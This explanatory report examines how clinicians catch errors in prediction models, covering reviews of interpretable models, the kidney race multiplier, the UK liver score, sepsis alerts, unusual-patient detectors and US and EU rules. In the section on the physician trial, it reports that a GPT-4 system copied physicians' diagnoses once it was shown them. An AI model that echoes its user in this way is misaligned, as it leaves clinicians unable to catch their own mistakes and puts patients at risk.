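Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than by chance. For these decisions it was 0.01. If every doctor had kept the four plausible graphs and removed the other four, it would have been 1. The researchers think the doctors had different standards. Some kept many graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched what they knew.

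### A review that removed 18 graphs

A team of reviewers can settle such disagreements by talking. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a review at the same hospital. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 85 graphs in four hours, or about three minutes per graph.

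The team found problems with 33 graphs and removed 18. Most often, in 17 cases, they couldn't work out what the graph meant for patients. Thirteen graphs contradicted medical knowledge, and eight reflected quirks in how the hospital had collected its data. Some graphs had more than one problem.

The most useful problem the team found was with a blood clotting test used in five of the graphs. A chart of the data showed that the hospital had started measuring clotting differently in 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied. Nobody had raised this before the review.

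It is harder to tell whether the other removals improved the model.

| Version of the model | Graphs | AUC on recent patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs only | 80 | 0.681 |
| With five graphs for pairs of inputs | 85 | 0.646 |
| After the review | 67 | 0.680 |

Most of the reviewed model's gain over the 85-graph version probably came from dropping the five graphs for pairs, although the researchers credit the review. The earlier test had already shown that adding those five graphs made performance worse. Compared with the 80-graph version, the reviewed model had almost the same AUC and did slightly worse on the researchers' main measure, which focuses on the few patients who return (0.119, down from 0.130).

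The asthma error showed that accuracy on old records is a poor test of such changes, so the main evidence that the removed graphs were wrong is the reviewers' own judgement. The reviewers acknowledged that they tended to think up explanations for odd graphs without clear evidence. They also acknowledged that when they found a graph hard to understand, they were more inclined to trust that the model had discovered something real.

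Most graphs had some fault, so the team removed only those with a clear problem that would affect many patients. That rule would be of little help to someone like Ms Brandt, whose problem is rare.

Reviewers also need a model small enough to read. In the 2020 study, the model with 68 graphs had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a version with 714 inputs. Reviewing the larger version's single-input graphs would take about 36 hours at three minutes each. That version also had more than 250,000 graphs for pairs of inputs.

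### Redrawing part of a graph

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets reviewers redraw part of a graph instead of deleting all of it. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the change affects.

A doctor on a research team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model was built with data on 26,564 patients. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The dip could make a sick child look healthier than they were, so the doctor flattened it.

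The team also edited the pneumonia model from Caruana's work. They set the effect of asthma to zero and smoothed the jump in risk at age 86 that the earlier researchers couldn't explain. The model gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they checked and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Nobody knew whether people over 100 really had a lower risk, but the doctors were more afraid of denying them care than of false alarms.

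Reviewers who worry about different errors would edit a model differently. Wang and colleagues say they might lower predicted risks instead for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms more dangerous than missed cases.

Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed much as the doctors in Münster had. Five thought an odd-looking stretch of one graph made sense. Two of those five flattened it anyway, one left the trend in place, and one wanted to ask finance experts first. One of them also worried that people could use the tool to add any relationship they liked.

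None of these studies tracked a model in use after experts reviewed it, so they can't show how many harmful mistakes the reviewers missed. Published formulas that have been in use for years provide some evidence about that.

### The race multiplier in kidney equations

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation combines that level with facts such as age and sex to give the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999, researchers modified an eGFR equation to adjust the results of Black patients. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps* (2026), the change was based on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine levels. A 2009 equation, CKD-EPI, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

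The multiplier was openly published as a single number in a formula, and someone had to enter the patient's race to use it. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) takes its title from the question they had to answer.

In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose two patients have the same creatinine, age and sex, and the equation gives both an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The patient who isn't Black qualifies. The Black patient's result is

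18 × 1.159 = 20.9

which is above the limit. That patient's unadjusted result would have to fall to 20 ÷ 1.159 = 17.3 before the waiting time could start. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) found that Black patients with kidney disease reached the limit a median of 1.9 years earlier if researchers left out the multiplier.

Experts could not tell from the formula alone whether the multiplier made it less accurate. An earlier study of the same group of patients had found that estimates with the multiplier were closer to direct measurements across the whole range of kidney function. The 2021 study found that the multiplier made estimates less accurate overall, and that it made kidneys look healthier than they were near the transplant limit, where a mistake can change a decision.

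*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes growing objections to treating race as a biological trait, which led several US organisations to reconsider the multiplier in 2019. Critics also asked how it should apply to people of more than one race. Between September 2020 and June 2021, a task force set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function. It heard from patients, trainees, health workers and members of the public, and recommended an equation without race.

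The US transplant network has prohibited race-based estimates for transplant purposes since 27 July 2022, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. The ban came 23 years after the 1999 change. A further policy, in effect since 5 January 2023, requires hospitals to find Black patients on their lists who should have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a median credit of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). AP reports that 7,484 of them had received a kidney.

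### How a liver score ranked younger patients low

Since 2018, the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient gets the first offer of most donated livers. It is not a simple model, since it uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, but it consists of regressions whose weights experts can examine. The score is

benefit = predicted survival with a transplant − predicted survival without one

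Both predictions stop at five years, because the developers did not have ready access to longer follow-up data when they built the score. The score therefore gives a patient who would live another 40 years with a new liver no more credit than one who would live another five.

Researchers later calculated scores for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Younger and older patients were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease, but their median predictions differed greatly:

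| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Survival without a transplant, up to five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Survival in the five years after a transplant differs little between patients, so the score mostly ranks them by how soon they would die without one. Counting whole lifetimes could reverse the order. If a transplant let the younger patient live 30 years and the older one 12, the younger would gain about 27.6 years and the older about 11.3.

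A patient group pointed this out in 2015, before the scheme began, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The group needed only a description of what the score predicted, not its weights, but the scheme went ahead with the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues note that public information about the score listed its inputs prominently, and suggest that people wrongly expect to find unfairness in the inputs instead of in what a model predicts.

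The problem became widely known through a patient, Sarah Meredith, whose story the Financial Times reported in November 2023. Meredith, who was 31, learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors did not know even the basics of it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then found a web calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how the score treated younger people. A doctor who had spotted the problem could not have corrected it for her, because the scheme did not let doctors override the score.

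The score's other fault was much harder to see in the formula, because the score uses separate regressions for patients with and without liver cancer, so no single weight shows how cancer affects the result. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with liver disease and then added cancer. Adding cancer lowered the patients' chance of being offered a liver, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant.

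Patient outcomes showed signs of a problem before Attia and colleagues published their simulation in March 2023. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the score's estimates in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*.

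Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) defend the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They found that fewer patients died on the waiting list in the first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The five-year limit might be acceptable if the scheme aimed only to prevent deaths on the list, but it works against the scheme's actual aim, which was to gain as many years of life as possible. According to BBC figures cited in Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, younger patients used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and the gap grew to 156 days under the score.

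The limit was still in place in September 2025, when patient groups used PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) to ask for more weight on years gained beyond it. NHS Blood and Transplant has completed a review of the scheme. Its *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the paper on cancer, as one of two people leading the changes.

### A regression that outsiders could not read

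The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression, and Dutta and colleagues report that its weights were fixed. Experts could have reviewed it much as they reviewed the kidney equation, but the model was proprietary, so outsiders had to compare its predictions with what happened to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in these tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that variation may come from differences in how researchers scored the model, since it makes many predictions for each patient.

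Those tests showed that the model could perform badly, but an AUC doesn't show which weights are at fault. Reviewers with access to the weights might have identified them, but they could also have missed them, as the liver score illustrates.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* studied 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. Epic's customers train this version on their own patients, so a careful review of one hospital's copy might miss faults in another's.

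### What exposed each mistake

| Mistake | What exposed it | Would hiding the weights or graphs have delayed this? |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting test in the readmission model | Graphs read alongside a chart of the data | Probably |
| Race multiplier | Objections to the formula, then measurements of kidney function | Probably |
| Five-year limit in the liver score | A description of what it predicts, then a web calculator | No |
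| Effect of cancer in the liver score | Outcomes on the waiting list, then simulated patients | Probably not |
| Poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model | Patient outcomes | Epic did hide them |

Being able to read the formula mattered most for the race multiplier. If a laboratory's program had applied the multiplier secretly, doctors would have had little reason to suspect it. Researchers could still have found the error by comparing estimates with direct measurements in Black patients, but only if someone had thought to check.

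To find the mistake in the liver score, people needed to know what it predicted and be able to try it on patients of their choice. A neural network with the same five-year limit and a public calculator would have given Meredith the same evidence. But anyone can build a calculator from a published formula, as Harrison's team did, whereas outsiders can test a black box this way only if its owner lets them.

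We can't tell from these cases how often expert review succeeds. We know about the race multiplier and the liver score because their faults went uncorrected long enough to harm patients. If reviewers remove a fault before a formula is published, we may never hear about it.

An open formula can also make it easier to repair the harm. A hospital can remove the race multiplier from an old CKD-EPI result by dividing it by 1.159. With a black box, it would need the original program and all the original inputs. But the hospital still needs the old result. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* reports that 104 of the 274 Black patients eligible for extra waiting time at one transplant centre lacked the necessary laboratory records, and only 109 received any time back.

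## Warnings and work sequences that help clinicians notice errors

Expert review misses some faults in a model, so clinicians will still see wrong outputs. A hospital can try to make these easier to catch by changing what clinicians see and when. It could warn them about patients unlike those in the model's training data, have them record a judgment before they see the output, hide the model's internals until they ask, display its uncertainty, or use the model to check their finished work. The clearest evidence that any of these measures helps people notice errors comes from studies of lay people, not clinicians.

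### How a program could recognise an unusual patient

To give a warning like the one in the apartment experiments, a hospital needs a program that can pick out strange patients by itself, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. One common method measures how far a new patient is from the most similar patients in the training data:

*d*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ *D*(*x*, *z*)

- *x* is the new patient.
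- *z* stands for each of the *K* most similar training patients in turn.
- *D* is the distance between two patients.

Age and breathing rate are measured on different scales, so the program divides each difference by the measurement's standard deviation, which describes how much it varies between patients. The program can then add the results to get *D*.

Suppose the developers of the invented chest infection score left out everyone on chemotherapy. The standard deviations are 20 years for age, 5 breaths a minute for breathing rate, 20 points for blood pressure and 4 billion cells per litre for white blood cell count. The table compares Ms Brandt with the three most similar training patients, none of whom was confused.

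| | Age | Breaths a minute | Systolic blood pressure | White cells (billion per litre) | Distance, score's inputs only | Distance, with white cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Brandt | 34 | 22 | 112 | 0.4 | | |
| Patient 1 | 36 | 22 | 114 | 12.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Patient 2 | 30 | 23 | 110 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Patient 3 | 38 | 21 | 116 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Average | | | | | 0.43 | 3.43 |

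For patient 1, the distance on the score's own inputs is 2/20 + 0/5 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the program warns whenever the average exceeds 2, it warns about Ms Brandt only when it also uses her white cell count. To detect a problem involving something the score leaves out, the program needs inputs that the score doesn't use.

A program that flags unusual patients can't simply compare them on every measurement. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, note that measurements unrelated to the outcome obscure meaningful differences between patients and make harmless oddities look important. Their program uses a random forest to choose measurements. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "over 65 and more than 30 breaths a minute". The program drops one condition from a rule and checks whether the patients who now fit it have different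 outcomes. If they do, the program uses that measurement when it compares patients.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes another kind of detector, a network trained to compress and then rebuild the records of one hospital's patients. If it rebuilds a new patient's record badly, that patient is probably unlike those patients. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, the best detector for a deep network that reads images of tissue slides had an AUC of 0.96 for telling unfamiliar slides from familiar ones.

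### Errors on ordinary-looking patients

These programs detect a lack of similar patients, which is only one reason a model can be wrong. If the developers had included even three patients like Ms Brandt, those three would be her nearest neighbours, and the program would classify her as familiar even though the score would still be wrong about her. Similarly, the pneumonia records included patients with asthma, so a detector would not have flagged another one as unfamiliar.

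Lu and Ishwaran describe a further limit of every method that checks only a patient's inputs. If a new strain of bacteria made the same symptoms twice as deadly, the new patients would look just like earlier ones, so nothing in their records could trigger a warning. To detect the change, someone has to compare the model's predictions with what later happens to patients.

Detectors can also miss patients who differ from those in the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), many methods fail to detect such patients in tables of medical data.

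Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, built a program that makes a second prediction from summary statistics of the training data and compares it with the model's own. Disagreement between the two is a warning sign. They tested the program on GRACE, a widely used score that estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or a similar emergency. GRACE was clearly less accurate for the 1% of patients whose predictions the program rated least reliable, and it underestimated their risk. A rival method based on distance worked badly, since GRACE was about as accurate for the patients that method flagged as for everyone else.

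This is good evidence that a program can find some of a score's weak spots, but Myers and colleagues tested it on records, not with doctors. If a model is wrong about 10% of patients, warnings on 1% of patients will miss at least nine in ten of its errors, and doctors may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

Warning about more patients would cover more errors but would also interrupt doctors more often when there is no error. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes this problem with Epic's sepsis model, which at one large hospital gave alerts on 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Those alerts were for a disease rather than for unusual patients, but staff who learn to ignore one kind of alert may well ignore the other.

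### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, an early and often-cited experiment.

The 199 participants were lay people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the scored questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

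| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people succeeded more than three times as often if they were forced to think, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people who were forced to think probably also rejected more correct advice. The three ways of forcing people to think did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

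People also tended to like and trust the designs less when the designs protected them better from wrong advice. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

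Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, although those students were not using AI. They also cite a trial in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them wrong recommendations, even though they had received 20 hours of training about AI. Teaching doctors to be careful therefore seems a poor substitute for changing how they work.

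### Physicians who answered before or after the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two work sequences among 70 US physicians. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases and propose next steps. One group saw an analysis from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered first, gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The AI also produced a summary of where it and the physician disagreed.

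Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who worked on their own first scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the analysis, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better with the AI first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

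That seems to count against having physicians answer first, but this AI was more accurate than the physicians, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial reports overall scores, so it doesn't show which order helped physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Among those who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The case for answering first remains plausible but unproven, as in the dermatology experiments, where order made no clear difference to accuracy.

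When physicians answered first, their diagnoses also influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% when it was not. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer did not reliably prevent this. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses can't help the physician notice errors in them, so a hospital should hide the physician's judgment from a language model until the model has answered. CURB65 doesn't have this problem, because its total depends only on the items the physician enters.

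Recording a doctor's first judgment is useful even if it doesn't make the doctor more accurate. The hospital can compare that judgment with the model's output and the patient's eventual diagnosis to learn how often its doctors abandon correct answers for wrong advice.

### Confidence figures and details on request

Uncertainty displays are meant to show clinicians which outputs to check. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did not do significantly better than people who saw only its advice and reasons. The AI displayed its confidence only when it was low.

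Confidence can also mislead where a warning matters most. If ten of 1,000 patients with a chest infection score of 0 died, a standard 95% interval for the group's risk runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That looks precise, but Ms Brandt's risk is 20%. The interval measures uncertainty about the group's average and doesn't show whether she belongs in the group. Complex models can also be confident when they are wrong. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* notes that a tumour classifier may give a high confidence score to a tumour type that was absent from its training data.

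Another option is to show a model's internals only when a clinician asks, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested for weights. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested something similar with heat maps in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. In their study, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. They saw only the AI's diagnosis for some X-rays and could also open a heat map for others.

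Two-factor retrieval, the method named in the paper's title, gives physicians a way to check the AI's diagnosis instead of an explanation of the AI's reasoning. Beside the diagnosis, the screen shows four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of that disease. If the patient's X-ray doesn't resemble them, the physician has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

| Help | Physicians right when the AI was right | Physicians right when the AI was wrong |
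|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis, heat map on request | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, although the five-point gain over the diagnosis alone could be due to chance. Neither the examples nor the heat maps helped physicians reject wrong diagnoses. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. But physicians without AI were right about only 24% of those X-rays, so the images were probably hard, and wrong advice couldn't have lowered accuracy much.

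Nobody in this study saw the weights of a simple model, so the study doesn't show whether hiding the weights until a doctor asks for them would prevent the harm seen in the apartment experiments.

### Letting the model check finished work

When a model checks a clinician's work only at the end, the clinician first reviews everything without its influence. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with providing the model's help from the start. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. A deep network suggested where arousals began. In the transparent version, scorers also saw the network's confidence over time and charts of the signals that had influenced it most. A separate method produced those charts to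 explain the deep network, which was not itself a simple model.

The study's main finding is that transparent help at a later review led to results about 30% better than black-box help. Kraft and colleagues measured results by dividing the scorers' F1 score by the network's own F1 score on the same recording. The F1 score combines the share of real arousals found with the share of marks that were correct.

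| Later review | Black box | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers with the network's help | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Network alone | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Scorers' result divided by the network's | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The scorers' own results were only about 13% better with transparent help. The rest of the 30% comes from the network doing worse on the recording used for that condition. Each condition used a single patient's recording for all eight scorers, so even the 13% might be due to an easier recording rather than the explanations. Dividing by the network's score is meant to adjust for differences in difficulty, but a recording that is hard for the network may not be hard for people.

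The result also depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues used the labels that had trained the network, and by that standard later review raised the scorers' average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. Against a consensus of the scorers and the original labels, it stayed at 0.57. The published counts show why: on average, scorers found about 13 more of the 76 agreed arousals after the review, but they also added about 34 false ones. The network had moved them towards its own standard without helping them tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. (The consensus is a shaky standard too, because the scorers agreed only slightly more often than chance.)

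Scorers mostly used the review to add marks. Only one of the eight deleted any of their own marks after black-box help, while four did after transparent help. This might mean explanations prompt people to reconsider their own work, but the two kinds of help were used on different recordings.

Sessions took longer when help came only after a first pass. The median was 38 minutes with the black box and 66 with the transparent version, compared with 18 and 36 when help was available from the start. Scorers' total counts of arousals, which doctors use for diagnosis, were closer to the original labels after this later review. Even so, six of the eight scorers preferred help from the start. One of them finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the network had marked, which scorers can't do during a first pass without help.

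Amoei and colleagues point out that a second check can catch a clinician's error only if the model doesn't make the same one. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases. The overlap is probably larger because some patients are hard for both.

The review could therefore correct at most 80 of the clinician's 95 errors. But if the clinician accepted every suggested change, those 80 errors would be replaced by the 60 that only the model made, leaving 75 wrong decisions instead of 95. Most of the possible benefit depends on settling at least 140 disagreements correctly. Amoei and colleagues advise sending these to a second clinician who has not seen either answer. That would protect patients better than leaving the first clinician to choose,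 but it would require a second opinion for about one patient in seven.

### How the measures work with different models

None of these measures requires a simple model, and two are harder to use with a score that doctors know by heart.

| Measure | With a points score | With a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about unusual patients | Possible, but the program must look beyond the score's few inputs | Possible, including for images |
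| Judgment recorded first | Weaker if doctors add up the points in their heads | Possible |
| Internals on request | Pointless if doctors remember the weights | Possible |
| Display of uncertainty | Possible, but silent about missing items | Possible, but can be confident about unfamiliar cases |
| Review of finished work | Possible if a computer calculates the score from the record | Possible |

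To the extent that these measures work, whether clinicians notice errors depends more on how the hospital organises their work than on how simple the model is. The apartment experiments are consistent with this, since participants corrected the same two-input formula better when they saw a warning or worked in a different order. But evidence that any of these measures helps clinicians detect errors is still limited.

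A short list of inputs makes one kind of warning easy to write. Someone who sees that the chest infection score has no item for a weakened immune system can print "not for patients on chemotherapy" at the top of the card. This warning needs no detector or training data, and Ms Brandt's doctor would see it before the total. A complex model could carry the same warning if its makers published its inputs, but it would be much harder to notice which one was missing from a list of thousands.

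## Rules that treat a reviewable model as a safer one

A line such as "not for patients on chemotherapy" can also affect how the law treats a model. In the United States, a company that gives doctors enough information to check its software's recommendations can sometimes avoid medical device regulation altogether. European Union lawmakers also rely on people to check AI systems, but only in addition to other safeguards.

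### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets out its current reading of the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
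- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations that such software presents", so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

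Under the first criterion, a network that reads images, such as the mammography network by Barnett and colleagues, remains a regulated device even if radiologists can follow how it works. The fourth criterion doesn't require a simple model. The FDA asks makers for a plain-language account "regardless of the complexity of the software". The account should cover the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of any studies that tested it. Makers may also describe the model's logic, but the FDA doesn't require access to its weights. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and point out missing or unexpected data.

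The FDA also advises makers to avoid information overload by showing the most important facts first and keeping further detail available. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested much the same after their apartment experiments.

### One program on each side of the line

Two of the FDA's examples show how much a program's exemption depends on disclosure. The exempt program in these examples lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It compares the diagnosis, test results and demographic facts in the patient's record with clinical guidelines. The doctor can see which guidelines it uses, how the patient matches their criteria and whether any expected information was missing. The decision isn't urgent, so the doctor should have time to check.

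The regulated program lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It analyzes the radiologist's report, not the image. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The decision again isn't urgent, and the label describes the program's purpose, users and patients. But the maker doesn't adequately disclose which facts the program uses from the record or which of them most influenced a recommendation. Doctors also can't find out whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or how the cases varied by breast density and ethnicity.

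The FDA tells readers to assume that the program in each example meets any criterion the example does not mention. The mammogram program therefore fails only the fourth criterion. Its maker could apparently escape regulation by supplying the missing information, without making the program more accurate or showing that doctors notice its mistakes. Disclosure might still help patients, since a hospital that learned of a weak test could refuse to buy the program.

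### What the exemption expects of a doctor

The FDA recognises that doctors may not check a system's advice properly. It defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Doctors may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

The FDA's main response is to exclude urgent decisions. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart disease and stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It also regulates sepsis alarms, however easy they are to understand. Urgency used to count under both the third and fourth criteria, but FDA staff explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry, that it now counts only under the fourth.

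Excluding urgent decisions is sensible, but people who have time can still miss a model's errors. The FDA supports its view of automation bias with a 2004 aerospace conference paper about time-critical systems. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians who had no patient waiting, and biased predictions still made them less accurate.

Suppose a company turned the invented chest infection score into software that listed options for patients who did not need an immediate decision. The software could describe the four items, the points and the studies in plain language. For Ms Brandt, it would report no missing data, because the doctor had filled in all four items and the software can't detect missing information about anything else.

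The FDA says that a program's inputs should not omit material information, and chemotherapy is material. But developers who had overlooked chemotherapy would not know they had omitted anything. A description of the patients in the original study might help more. If it showed that none were on chemotherapy, a careful doctor could tell, even without seeing the score's weights, that the score had never been tested on anyone like Ms Brandt.

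### The US disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A separate US rule required disclosure rather than making it a way to qualify for an exemption. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic health record systems. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified systems, according to the department's announcement of the rule (HHS, 2023).

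From January 2025, developers of certified systems that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 facts about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what these covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how developers tested it and how well it performed
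- how they would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. HHS expected clinical users to be able to "assess such algorithms for fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety." To assess validity, a user has to know, for example, whether a test included enough patients and whether its results apply to the local hospital. A hospital committee with a statistician could use the 31 facts to make these judgments, but most doctors could not do so while seeing patients.

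In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the disclosure requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

ONC published its final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule removes the disclosure and risk management duties from 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. If so, HHS was wrong to expect clinicians to use them to judge a tool's safety. But this evidence comes from companies that bore the cost of making the disclosures, and it concerns clinicians rather than the people who choose software for a hospital.

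Committees and outside researchers could have reviewed models using the same facts, even if no doctor read them. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves. They can still demand the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

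### Transparency and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on makers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical ones. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks.

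Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it has to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. The article also requires makers to design the system so that this person can stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

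The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for high-risk AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, makers of such devices do not yet have to comply with these duties.

Article 14 requires more than the US exemption does, because a hospital could comply only by having someone able to act on a mistake. The UK liver scheme, by contrast, gave doctors no power to override the score. Awareness of automation bias is probably weak protection, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had received AI training.

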